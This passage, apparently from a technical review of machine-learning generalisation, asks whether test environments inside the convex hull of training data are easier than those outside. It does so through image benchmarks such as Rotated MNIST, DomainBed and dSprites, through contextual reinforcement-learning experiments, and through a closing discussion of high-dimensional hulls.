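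If the training and test distributions are independent draws from the same source, Li and colleagues can bound the probability that a new one falls outside a slightly larger ball. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$\nu + \frac{C}{\gamma\sqrt M} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of training distributions, $\gamma$ is the enlargement and $C$ is a constant. The mixture hull has no comparable guarantee, since a new distribution may have no chance of being an exact mixture. But the bound needs many training distributions. With 50 of them and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone is 0.17.

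*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) guards against all distributions within a given distance of *every* training distribution. These distributions form the overlap of several balls, like the reference set of Sicilia and colleagues. Each additional training distribution adds a constraint, so if the distances stay the same, the set can only shrink, whereas the hull can only grow. Using the overlap makes sense if we see each data set as evidence about one unknown target, such as several imperfect surveys of the same population. *Harnessing Heterogeneous Data for Conditional Optimization via Optimal Transport* (2026) also builds its set from distances to several data sets, for decisions that depend on information about the case at hand. Li and colleagues point out that choosing the distances takes prior knowledge of how far the target may be from each source.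 If the distances are too small, the set may exclude the test environment or even be empty.

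## What do image experiments with held-out environments show?

Most image experiments on this question vary one property of the pictures, such as their angle, and test a network at values it hasn't seen in training. They therefore test the factor hull, not the mixture hull used in the theorems. In this section, "hull" means the factor hull unless we say otherwise.

### Rotated digits

The cleanest comparison uses Rotated MNIST, which contains handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. A network trains on five of these angles and has to recognise digits at the sixth. The sixth angle lies outside the hull of the other five if it is 0 or 75 degrees, and inside it otherwise.

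Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced the DomainBed benchmarks and ran this test for every angle. Chen and colleagues later published another set of results. These are the accuracies of ERM at the held-out angle, in per cent:

| Results from | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 95.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.7 |
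| Chen and colleagues | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |

In the first set, accuracy averages 96.15 per cent at the two end angles and 99.0 per cent at the four middle ones, a gap of 2.85 points. In the later set, the gap is 3.2 points. In both sets, the networks make nearly four times as many mistakes at the end angles as at the middle ones.

The gap hardly depends on the training method. It was between 2.6 and 3.2 points for the nine methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared, including group DRO and domain-adversarial training. ERM's gap was still 2.5 points when they used data from the test angle to choose between networks.

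The networks do better inside the hull, but the middle angles are also closer to the training data. The middle angles have a training angle 15 degrees away on each side, while the end angles have one on only one side. The average distance to the five training angles is 45 degrees for the end angles and 27 or 33 degrees for the middle ones. The slant of people's handwriting may add to the difference, because it moves a digit at 45 degrees closer to one of the training angles whichever way the digit leans, but can move a digit at 0 degrees further from all of them.

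The gap was larger in earlier studies, which usually repeated the same 1,000 digits at every angle. Among the older results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected, the gap is 10.6 points for one method from 2018 and 6.0 for another from 2019. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used all of MNIST and tuned their networks carefully, the gap shrank to about three points at the same angles.

Three of the nine older methods also did badly at 45 degrees. The earliest, from 2015, reached 78.6 per cent there, less than at 0 degrees (82.5) or 75 degrees (80.5), even though it had trained at 30 and 60. The other six had no such dip, so the cause was probably the methods or the data rather than the position of the angle.

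Accuracy falls much further when the test angles continue well past the training range. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (2025) reports one such test, in which ERM reached 56.8 per cent at the first of six successive angles, 37.8 at the third and 43.6 at the last. Its accuracy may have risen slightly after the third angle because digits such as 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down. A method that models how the digits change from angle to angle reached 75.1 per cent at the first angle, but only 39.7 at the last.

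### Does more data help outside the hull?

Zhang and colleagues studied how the error changes as the training set grows. For the rotated birds and cats, they trained a small network ten times at each size of the training set. They also varied the blur and the style of pictures, and swapped one collection of photographs for another:

| Pictures | Training | Test | Error as the training set grows |
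|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and cats | 0° and 60° | 30° to 150° | falls at small angles; falls and then rises at large ones |
| Birds and cats | blur levels 0 and 3 | blur levels 2 to 20 | falls at low levels; no steady fall at extreme ones |
| Digits | 0° and 30° | 15° to 60° | falls at every angle, but more slowly at larger ones |
| PACS | sketches and paintings | cartoons | falls quickly |
| PACS and DomainNet | drawings and sketches | graphics | falls slightly and stays high |
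| CINIC-10 | photographs from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet | photographs from the other | falls steadily |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rising errors to overfitting, saying that with more data the network learns patterns specific to the training angles or blur levels. They also see the results as support for their theorem about the mixture hull, although the number of training examples doesn't appear in that theorem.

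The factor hull doesn't fit these results well either. The digits at 45 degrees lie outside the hull of 0 and 30, but the error there still fell as the training set grew, though it fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher value than at smaller angles. For birds and cats, Zhang and colleagues describe a change from "small" to "large" rotations, not at 60 degrees, where the hull ends. We'd expect these patterns if the error depended on how far the test pictures are from the training pictures.

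The results on CINIC-10 support the same conclusion. CINIC-10 combines the photographs of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. When the networks were trained on only one of these sources, the other lay outside the mixture hull, but they still did well on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two sources aren't very different.

In another experiment, networks trained on two tasks, such as telling frogs from horses and ships from trucks, were tested on a third, such as telling birds from cats. More data hardly helped. We can learn little about convex hulls from this result, because nothing in the training data determines which of the two new classes should get which label.

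### Held-out styles

PACS and DomainNet contain pictures in different styles. Styles have no natural order, so we can't use the factor hull to decide which styles lie between others. Each style lies outside the mixture hull of the rest, as we saw with the sketches in PACS. If error depended only on hull membership, all held-out styles should be about equally hard.

They are not. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found these accuracies for ERM when they held out each style in turn, in per cent:

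| PACS style | Accuracy | DomainNet style | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.8 | Photographs | 60.6 |
| Paintings | 88.1 | Clip art | 58.4 |
| Sketches | 79.1 | Sketches | 49.7 |
| Cartoons | 77.9 | Paintings | 46.3 |
| | | Infographics | 19.2 |
| | | Quick drawings | 12.8 |

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports similar ERM results on DomainNet, ranging from 61.2 per cent down to 13.4 per cent on quick drawings. The two sets of results aren't fully independent, since the ERM figures for a third benchmark, with pictures from wildlife cameras, are identical. A method called DynMoE reached 28.6 per cent on quick drawings, although that style was just as far outside the hull for DynMoE as for ERM.

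Some styles are probably harder than others. A doodle contains less information than a photograph, so even a network trained on doodles might make many mistakes. To measure how much of the error comes from the change of style, we'd need to compare each result with that of a network trained on the held-out style.

Accuracy on photographs was probably also high because the networks had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs before the experiment began, so photographs weren't a new style for them. The same problem arises for models trained on pictures and text from the web. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that we should expect success on such benchmarks. They ask why a network that has only seen realistic photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and point out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect some.

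### The number of training environments

In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether more training environments help. They used PACS, Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) and Digits-DG (four collections of digits). For each held-out environment, they trained networks on one, two or three of the others. They also trained networks on six environments, three of which they made artificially with MixStyle, which blends the styles of two environments by mixing summary statistics of their learned features.

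As Wang, Bai and colleagues added training environments, the difference between test error and average training error usually shrank. However, the results fluctuated without a clear pattern when the test images were photographs from PACS, and the number of environments mattered less when they were clip art from Office-Home. The researchers conjecture that the photographs resemble the training styles closely enough to be easy even with few environments, and that clip art is too different from them to benefit much from more. These networks, too, were pretrained on other images.

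The difference between test and training error can shrink without test error falling, because a network trained on three styles may make more training errors than one trained on a single style. Training on more environments also meant training on more pictures (between 1,670 and 3,929 for each added environment in PACS), so we can't tell whether variety or quantity reduced the difference.

Each artificial environment has style statistics that are a weighted average of those of two training environments, so adding it doesn't enlarge the hull of these statistics. This makes the artificial environments a useful test of the hull account. If they improve accuracy on a held-out style, they must do so in some other way, perhaps by filling gaps inside the hull or by making the network rely less on style.

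### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, varied several factors at once. Each of their pictures is the product of a few known factors, such as size, position and colour, and a model has to estimate these factors from the picture. They compared 17 kinds of model and trained more than 2,000 in total. About 30 per cent of the pictures were for training, and they chose these in four ways:

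- *Random:* a random sample of all pictures.
- *Interpolation:* no pictures with certain values in the middle of a factor's range, for example every fifth orientation.
- *Extrapolation:* no pictures with the highest values of a factor.
- *New combinations:* only pictures in which at least one of several factors is near the bottom of its range. Every value of every factor occurs, but high values of all these factors never occur together.

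The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. These are the scores of two networks, a small convolutional one and the larger ResNet-50, both trained from scratch:

| Pictures | Network | Random | Interpolation | New combinations | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | small | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
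| | ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Shapes3D (objects in a room) | small | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| CelebGlow (generated faces) | small | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

All 17 kinds of model did better at interpolation than extrapolation on all three image datasets. Scores on the random split of dSprites are below 1 partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its orientation can't be determined from the image. When Schott and colleagues limited rotations to less than 90 degrees, the small network scored 1.00 on the random split, 0.997 on interpolation and 0.78 on extrapolation.

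Interpolation didn't always work. The fourth set of pictures, MPI3D, shows real objects on a robot arm. One model that learns its features without labels scored 0.79 on the random split, but only 0.11 on interpolation and below zero on the other two splits. Some factors in MPI3D have only three values, so the middle value is a large step from either of the others. Results on computer-generated versions of the same scenes were similar, so the use of photographs wasn't the problem. Schott and colleagues suspect that the scenes are harder because objects turn in three dimensions and hide parts of themselves.

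As with the rotated digits, test pictures inside the hull were usually also closer to the training pictures than those outside it. In dSprites, every position left out for interpolation is one step from positions in the training set, while those left out for extrapolation are up to seven steps beyond the training set.

The new combinations are more informative because many of them lie inside the hull but far from any training picture. In dSprites, the relevant factors are orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. For example, the training set contains three pictures that each have a different one of these factors at the bottom of its range and the other two at the top. Their average lies inside the hull, two thirds of the way up all three ranges, but no training picture is near it. Only combinations closer to the top corner lie outside. By our count, about four fifths of the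 test pictures are inside.

In dSprites, 11 of the 17 kinds of model did worse on new combinations than on extrapolation. Hull membership would lead us to expect the opposite, because all the extrapolation test pictures are outside the hull. The differences were slight for some models, including ResNet-50, but the small network scored 0.33 on new combinations and 0.58 on extrapolation.

Distance could explain the results on dSprites but not those on Shapes3D, where the new combinations are just as far from the training pictures, yet 16 of the 17 kinds of model still scored above 0.93. Schott and colleagues think this is because the floor, the walls and the object are almost always in the same place. A network can then read each colour from a fixed part of the picture without having seen the colours together. In dSprites, the shape moves and turns, so the factors affect the same pixels.

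Extrapolation is also harder here than in the rotated-digit experiment, because the model has to give answers that were never correct in training. For example, a network that has only seen small and medium-sized shapes has to report that a shape is large. Schott and colleagues found that models mostly gave values within the training range, closer to the average than the true values were. Different models made similar mistakes.

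When only one factor was outside its training range, the models estimated the other factors almost as well as on the random split, though the results varied more. Estimating those other factors is closer to the usual task in domain generalisation, where the network predicts a familiar label while another factor changes. A classifier would therefore probably do better on the same pictures than the low extrapolation scores suggest.

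### Attempts to widen the hull

If networks do badly outside the hull, we could try to enlarge it. Zhang and colleagues tried several techniques on the birds and cats, again training at 0 and 60 degrees and testing at 30 and 135 degrees. They say the techniques that worked did so by widening the hull of the training data.

*Augmentation* adds altered copies of the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues used random crops, flips and padding. This increased the error when there were few training pictures and reduced it when there were more. At 135 degrees, it also counteracted the rise in error. Only the flips change the angle. A left-to-right flip turns a bird at 60 degrees into a mirrored bird at −60 degrees, so the training angles then run from −60 to 60. An upside-down flip turns the same bird into a mirrored one at 120 degrees, and an upright bird into a mirrored one at 180, which puts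 135 degrees inside the hull. Augmentation could therefore have helped at 135 degrees by widening the hull only if it included upside-down flips.

*Pretraining* on ImageNet photographs from CINIC-10 greatly reduced the error when there were few training pictures. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and the error at 135 degrees still rose. Most of these photographs were presumably upright, so they would hardly have widened the range of angles. A simpler explanation is that the network had already learned features that help tell animals apart at any angle.

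Tuning the training procedure on data from the training angles changed little, as we might expect, since it adds no new pictures.

*Data selection* means training on only some of the available pictures. Zhang and colleagues either picked pictures at random or trained a second model to pick ones whose features were as far apart as possible. They tested both methods on birds and cats at 135 degrees and on PACS. Both raised the error when there were few pictures and lowered it when there were many.

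They say that selection works by expanding the hull, but leaving out training pictures can only shrink the factor hull and the point hull or keep them the same. The training angles still run from 0 to 60 degrees. Random selection also helped, so the benefit may instead come from the noise that selection adds to training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual pictures.

Schott and colleagues also tested augmentation by erasing parts of pictures, adding noise, shearing and blurring. On average, this did not significantly improve extrapolation. None of these changes makes an object larger, for example, so they don't extend the range of the factors that mattered in the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. For example, a network that sees the same picture in many colours learns to ignore colour. On this view, augmentation helps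 when the alterations resemble the difference between the training and test environments.

### A test with real mixtures

DomainBed also contains a test of the mixture hull. The last section discussed the coloured digits with the usual test environment, where colour matches the label in 10 per cent of the pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also held out each of the other two, where it matches in 80 and 90 per cent. When held out, the 80 per cent environment is an exact mixture of the remaining ones, since 0.875 × 90 + 0.125 × 10 = 80. These are ERM's accuracies:

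| Held-out environment | Weights on the other two | Position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% matching | 0.875 and 0.125 | inside the mixture hull | 73.2% |
| 90% matching | 1.14 and −0.14 | just outside | 72.7% |
| 10% matching | 8 and −7 | far outside | 10.0% |

Accuracy fell by half a point when the test environment crossed the edge of the mixture hull, and by more than 60 points when it was far outside. Chen and colleagues found almost the same accuracies: 72.9, 72.2 and 10.1 per cent.

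The pooled training data explain all three results. When colours match in 80 or 90 per cent of the test environment, they match in 50 or 45 per cent of the training data, respectively. Colour is almost useless at those rates, so the network learns to use shape, which is correct at most 75 per cent of the time. When colours match in 10 per cent of the test environment, they match in 85 per cent of the training data, so the network follows colour, as in the last section. The position of the test environment matters here only because it determines which environments are left for training.

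### Separating membership from distance

To separate the two explanations, an experiment must change whether a test environment is inside the hull without moving it closer to the training data. One could start with a network trained on photographs at 60 degrees and test it at 40 and 80 degrees. Both angles are 20 degrees from the training data and outside the hull, which is the single point 60 degrees.

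Next, we train a second network on the same photographs plus others at 0 degrees. This puts 40 degrees inside the hull and leaves 80 outside. We then compare how much the error falls at each angle, so it doesn't matter if one angle is harder to begin with. A third network, with the extra photographs also at 60 degrees, would show how much of the improvement comes from having more data.

If the error falls more at 40 degrees than at 80, the reason could still be that 40 is closer to 0. So we repeat the experiment with the extra photographs at −30 and then at −60 degrees, which keeps the test angle of 40 inside the hull but further from the extra photographs. Distance is the better explanation if the advantage at 40 shrinks, and being inside the hull is the better explanation if it stays the same.

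One could also use the same network to test how well the theorems about mixtures carry over to the factor hull. For a network trained at 0 and 60 degrees, one could compare the error on a test set with half its photographs at each angle, which is an exact mixture, with the error on a test set at 30 degrees. Any difference would come from the unseen angle, even though both test sets lie inside the factor hull.

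## Do reinforcement-learning agents show the same pattern?

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, and learns which choices bring the most reward in the long run. Researchers mostly train such agents in simulators with adjustable settings, so they can test the same agent at many points inside and outside the factor hull. In this section, "hull" means the factor hull unless we name another.

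### Families of environments

The usual description of such a family is the *contextual Markov decision process*. A *context* $c$ is a list of factor values, such as a friction of 0.7 and a gravity of 1. It stays fixed during an episode (one attempt at the task) but can change between episodes. The context may affect the starting state, the rewards, the agent's observations, and the probability $T_c(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy* $\pi$, and the expected total reward from an episode under that policy is its *return*. The return replaces the risk, except that higher is better.

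In the scheme of Kirk and colleagues, an experimenter first chooses the shape of the set of training contexts. With two factors, the main options are:

- a rectangle, where both factors vary independently;
- an L with thick arms, where one factor varies widely only while the other stays close to a fixed value;
- an L with thin arms, where only one factor varies at a time.

The friction and gravity example from the first section is a thin L. Either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or the other way round. These are some possible tests:

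| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test | In the hull? | Distance to nearest training context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | interpolation | yes | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | unseen combination | yes | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | unseen combination | no | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | extrapolation along friction | no | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | extrapolation along both | no | 0.61 |

The unseen combinations are the most informative. After training on a full rectangle, a context lies in the hull exactly when each of its values lies in the training range, and there is usually a training context close by. After training on an L, a context can lie outside the hull even if each of its values is in the training range, and a context in the hull can be farther from the training contexts than one outside it. For example, a context with friction and gravity both at 0.8 lies in the hull, but it is twice as far from the training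 contexts as one with a friction of 0.4 and normal gravity, which lies outside.

The hull of a thin L-shaped training set is a triangle that covers half of the surrounding box. If training instead varies each factor up and down from a middle value, the training set is a cross and its hull is a diamond, which also covers half of the box. With $d$ factors, the share is $1/d!$ for both shapes, so it is a sixth for three factors and 1/120 for five. If an agent trains on one factor at a time, most new combinations of several factors will therefore lie outside the hull, even though the agent has seen each value in training. Thicker arms increase the share. If each arm is a fifth as wide as the box, the hull of a two-factor L covers 68 per cent of the box.

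Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along ordered factors to be easiest and extrapolation to be harder, especially along several factors at once. They doubt that standard methods can extrapolate at all, because nothing in training determines how the policy should behave at entirely new values. They also expect a wider training range to help, even when the test lies outside it.

### Three training shapes on one task

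Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, tried all three shapes on CartPole, a simple task where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They varied the length of the pole and the time between the agent's decisions. For each shape, they sampled 1,000 contexts for training and 1,000 for testing, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. One agent received no information about the context, while another received it as an extra input. (According to the paper, this input was pole length and gravity, but gravity didn't vary, so this is presumably a slip.)

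After training on the rectangle, both agents did fairly well inside it and in fairly large areas outside it, especially the agent that received the context. The hardest contexts combined long intervals between decisions with extreme pole lengths. The agent without the context generally did well at short intervals, which give it more chances to correct the pole. Contexts equally far outside the hull can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

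After training on either L, neither agent handled unseen combinations reliably. Benjamins and colleagues map the results across the test contexts rather than averaging them by region, so it's hard to say how much worse the agents did in the part of the box outside the hull. But the failures fit the dSprites image experiments, where new combinations were often harder than extrapolation.

A wider training set didn't always help. The agent that received the context handled more of the long intervals than the other agent, and training on the thin L gave it the largest advantage. Benjamins and colleagues call this counterintuitive because they expected more varied training to improve generalisation.

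The results also depended on which factors varied. The agent without context information did much better when pole length and gravity varied together. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel. This is plausible because how fast a pole tips over depends mainly on gravity divided by length. Doubling both may take a context far outside the hull while hardly changing how the pole falls.

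Benjamins and colleagues use "interpolation" more broadly than Kirk and colleagues, for every test where at least one factor is inside its training range. They would count a friction of 0.4 with normal gravity as interpolation, while Kirk and colleagues would count it as extrapolation along one factor.

### Scores inside and outside the training range

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) is an early comparison using six simulated tasks, including CartPole and two walking robots, with two or three factors varied in each. Agents trained either on the default setting or on random settings from a box around it. The most distant tests used extreme settings, where every factor lay outside its range in the box, so they included no unseen combinations of familiar values. In Hopper, for example, a one-legged robot had a power between 0.6 and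 0.9 in the box, and between 0.4 and 0.6 or 0.9 and 1.1 in the extreme settings.

The score is the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres. A2C and PPO are two standard learning algorithms:

| Algorithm | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85.2 | 59.3 |

Packer and colleagues tested ten combinations of algorithm and network, and all of them had a lower score for extrapolation than for interpolation. EPOpt resembles worst-group training because, after an initial phase that uses all episodes, it updates the policy using only the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward. It improved PPO's average scores inside and outside the box, but made PPO generalise worse on three of the six tasks. With A2C, it mostly failed to learn.

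The scores exaggerate the effect of leaving the box. The interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on random settings from the box. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from agents trained only on the default setting. Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default setting would struggle in the box and fail at the extremes. Part of the gap is therefore by design. They also trained some agents on the extreme settings, which could show how hard those settings are in themselves, but neither score uses those results.

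The gap also varied greatly between tasks. On CartPole, A2C succeeded in 100 per cent of episodes inside the box and had an extrapolation score of 93.6. On Hopper, PPO succeeded in 39.7 per cent of episodes inside the box and had an extrapolation score of 10.4. So standard methods can extrapolate along several factors, contrary to what Kirk and colleagues would expect, but they sometimes do badly even on new settings from the training box.

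Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give separate scores for tests inside and outside the range of a single factor. Their agents trained on five or six values of the factor and had to infer it from earlier steps. A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and a score of 1 matches an agent that trained only on the default value:

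| Task | Factor | Training range | Test range | Score inside | Score outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | time between states | 0.007 to 0.057 | 0.002 to 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | torso mass | 25 to 75 | 1 to 100 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Pendulum | length | 0.07 to 1.58 | 0.01 to 10 | 1.01 | −0.03 |
| MountainCar | engine power | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | 0.32 | −0.12 |

The agents' performance collapsed outside the training range on Pendulum but not on CartPole or Ant. The tests differ in how far they extrapolate, since the longest test pendulum is more than six times as long as the longest in training, while the heaviest test robot is only a third heavier than the heaviest in training. The results also depended on the learning method. On MountainCar, a competing method that learns to infer the context separately from the policy scored 0.58 inside the range and 0.55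 outside it.

These scores don't show that the CartPole agent did equally well inside and outside the convex hull. A score of 1 only means that it matched the agent trained on the default value in the same test context, and both may have done badly there. An agent can also get a low return without having failed to generalise. Benjamins and colleagues point out that changing the context can lower the best possible return and, in extreme cases, make the task impossible.

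### Why the guarantee for mixtures doesn't apply

For the mixture hull, we saw that the risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the training risks. A version of this holds for agents. The probability that policy $\pi$ produces a particular sequence $\tau$ of states and actions in context $c$ is

$$P_c^\pi(\tau) = p_c(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T_c(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $p_c(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state. If we pick one of the training contexts at random before each episode, the distribution over sequences is a mixture of the training distributions, and the expected return is the average of the training returns. But a gravity of 0.75 is not a random choice between 0.5 and 1. Every step of the episode differs from what the agent would experience in either training context.

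Averaging the transition probabilities doesn't restore the guarantee either. Suppose a robot crosses a bridge in two steps and falls only if the wind pushes it on both. In context A, the wind always pushes it on the first step and never on the second. In context B, the reverse happens. The robot always gets across in both contexts. If we average the transition probabilities, the wind pushes it with probability ½ on each step, so it falls in a quarter of all episodes. The probability of an episode is the product of its step probabilities, and averaging these across contexts before multiplying them generally gives a different result from averaging afterwards.

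The agent's own actions make this worse because, unlike a classifier's predictions, they affect its next input. If the agent pushes the cart slightly too hard, the pole ends up at an angle that may have been rare in training, where the agent is more likely to make another mistake. A small difference in gravity can therefore lead to very different states by the end of an episode, even if its effect at each step is tiny.

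### When the best action reverses inside the hull

The best action can also change abruptly between two training contexts. In the MountainCar experiment, the agent has to drive a car up a hill, and the engine's power ranges from −5 to 5 in training. Negative power turns a push to the right into a push to the left, so the best action reverses when the power changes sign. One test value is 0, in the middle of the hull, where the engine does nothing and no policy can get the car up the hill.

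Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, built a benchmark around such reversals. In one task, the agent has to keep a number $x$ close to zero by choosing an action $a$, which changes $x$ at the rate

$$\dot x = c_1 a + c_2 a^2.$$

The training contexts have $c_1$ and $c_2$ between −5 and 5. Suppose $x$ is too high. In the context (4, 2), the action −1 lowers $x$ at a rate of 2, while the action 1 raises it at a rate of 6. In the context (−4, 2), the effects of the two actions are swapped. Halfway between them, at (0, 2), the rate is $2a^2$, which is never negative, so the agent can't lower $x$ and the context is unsolvable, even though both training contexts are solvable. At (8, 6), which lies outside the hull along both factors, the action −1 lowers $x$ at a rate of 2, just as it does at (4, 2).

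Comparing two nearly identical tasks shows how much reversals matter in practice. In both, an agent pushes a weight of varying mass to a goal. In one, friction also varies, and in the other, the controls are reversed in half of the possible contexts. Benad and colleagues trained one agent on many contexts without giving it any information about them, a method called *domain randomisation*, and gave another agent the context as an input. With varying friction, the first agent scored 69 out of 100 and the second 65. When the controls could be reversed, the first scored 16 and the second 72.

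The pattern is similar across the whole benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Tasks where one policy suits most contexts | Tasks where contexts need conflicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Receives the context | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Remembers earlier steps | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| New method of Benad and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.80 |

These scores pool the training contexts with new contexts inside and outside the training range, so they don't measure the effect of leaving the hull. In the tasks with reversed controls, both switch positions occurred in training, and the tests outside the range changed only a factor such as mass or length. The agent trained with domain randomisation therefore did badly on conflicts it had already seen in training.

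### Telling the agent its context

Benjamins and colleagues prove that a policy that sees only the current state can be optimal in two contexts only if every state that can occur in both has an action that is optimal in both. Otherwise, the agent needs to know its context to act optimally. For example, if one action earns 10 points in the first context and 1 in the second, while another earns 1 in the first and 10 in the second, any fixed choice is wrong in one of the contexts.

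Conflicts can lower performance even without a complete reversal. Benjamins and colleagues trained a CartPole agent on 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75, without telling it the length, and trained a specialist on each length. They tested the agents on the same 64 lengths, so the general agent didn't have to generalise to new ones, but it still completed about 40 per cent fewer episodes than the specialists.

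An agent that receives the context as an input can choose different actions in the same state, depending on the context. Ndir and colleagues scored agents by the area under the curve of rewards during training. On MountainCar, an agent that wasn't given the engine's power scored 1,722, while one that was given it scored 1,104,599. On CartPole, where the best actions conflict less between contexts, the two agents' scores were within about 1 per cent of each other.

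But the extra input can also hurt performance. In the Ant task, the agent that received the robot's mass had a total of −20,673, while the agent without it reached 57,552. Benjamins and colleagues also found mixed results. When a simulated walker moved through fluids of different viscosity, an agent that received the viscosity learned faster and failed less often in new contexts. With pendulums of different lengths, receiving the length made no meaningful difference on average. It helped in some new contexts, but in others the agent without it performed far better.

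One possible reason is that a network must learn from a few training contexts how its behaviour should depend on the new input, and what it learns may be wrong for unseen values. Benad and colleagues try to avoid this by giving the agent less detail about the context. Their method infers the context from recent steps by learning to predict the next state. A second network uses the inferred context to set some of the policy's weights, which makes it easier to reverse an action completely. In the tests they examined, the method retained whether the controls were reversed but less information about exact masses. On held-out contexts, it scored 58.1 per cent higher on average than domain randomisation and 11.5 per cent higher than an agent given the true context as an input.

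### Linearising around one training context

Sometimes only one training context is available, for instance because building another robot would be too expensive. The hull is then a single point, and every other context requires extrapolation. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) shows that extrapolation can still work if we know how the context affects the environment.

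Suppose the next state is $f(s, a, c)$ and all the training data come from context $c_0$. For a nearby context, we can approximate the next state by a straight line:

$$f(s,a,c) \approx f(s,a,c_0) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}(s,a,c_0)\,(c - c_0).$$

The method takes a recorded step, shifts the next state and the reward to roughly what they would have been in context $c$, and trains the agent on the altered step with $c$ as an input. The derivatives used for the shift have to come from the simulator or from known equations.

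Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the resulting error in the predicted return is at most proportional to the square of the distance between $c$ and $c_0$. In a small grid world where they could calculate the exact error, it grew roughly as the square of the distance.

The theorem assumes that transitions and rewards vary smoothly with the context. It also requires the agent to discount future rewards heavily or to have a policy whose actions change little with the state and context. A reward one step later usually counts $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now. If the next state is the current state plus a change that depends on the action and context, the theorem requires $\gamma < 1/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the largest rate at which the policy's actions change. For $L = 1$, $\gamma$ must be below 0.5, but both Benad and colleagues and Ndir and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$.

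The experiments go beyond these conditions. Chapman and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on one context and with training on real data from nearby contexts. When a simulated cheetah had to run at a given speed, the method did nearly as well at speeds between 0 and 2 as on the training context, while ordinary training got worse. But above 2.6, ordinary training did best. In most experiments, the method did about as well as training on real data from nearby contexts, and in some it did better.

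Linearising the environment can work even when the best action changes abruptly. In the simplest experiment, the agent earns rewards by moving in the direction $c$, so its best action reverses when $c$ changes sign. The method still did much better than ordinary training, because the effect of each action changes smoothly with $c$. It should also work in the task from Benad and colleagues with the number $x$. The rate $c_1 a + c_2 a^2$ is linear in the context, so data from (4, 2) are enough to predict exactly what each action does at (−4, 2). An agent that knows its context could then learn to reverse its actions without training there.

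## Does distance from the training data predict error better than hull membership?

In most image experiments, test pictures inside the factor hull were also closer to the training pictures, so we couldn't tell whether membership or distance mattered. Individual examples are easier to study than environments because one test set contains thousands of them at different distances from the training data. We therefore begin with the point hull, which is what "hull" means until we return to mixtures.

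### How many points does it take to surround a new one?

Balestriero and colleagues base their claim about high dimensions on Bárány and Füredi's 1988 theorem about random points in a $d$-dimensional ball. They interpret the theorem as being about whether a new point lies in the hull of the earlier ones.

The original theorem is about whether *any* of the points lies in the hull of the others. Almost certainly none does if there are far fewer than $2^{d/2}$ points, and almost certainly at least one does if there are far more. But even if one of a quadrillion points lies in the hull of the others, a new point may have almost no chance of falling inside the hull.

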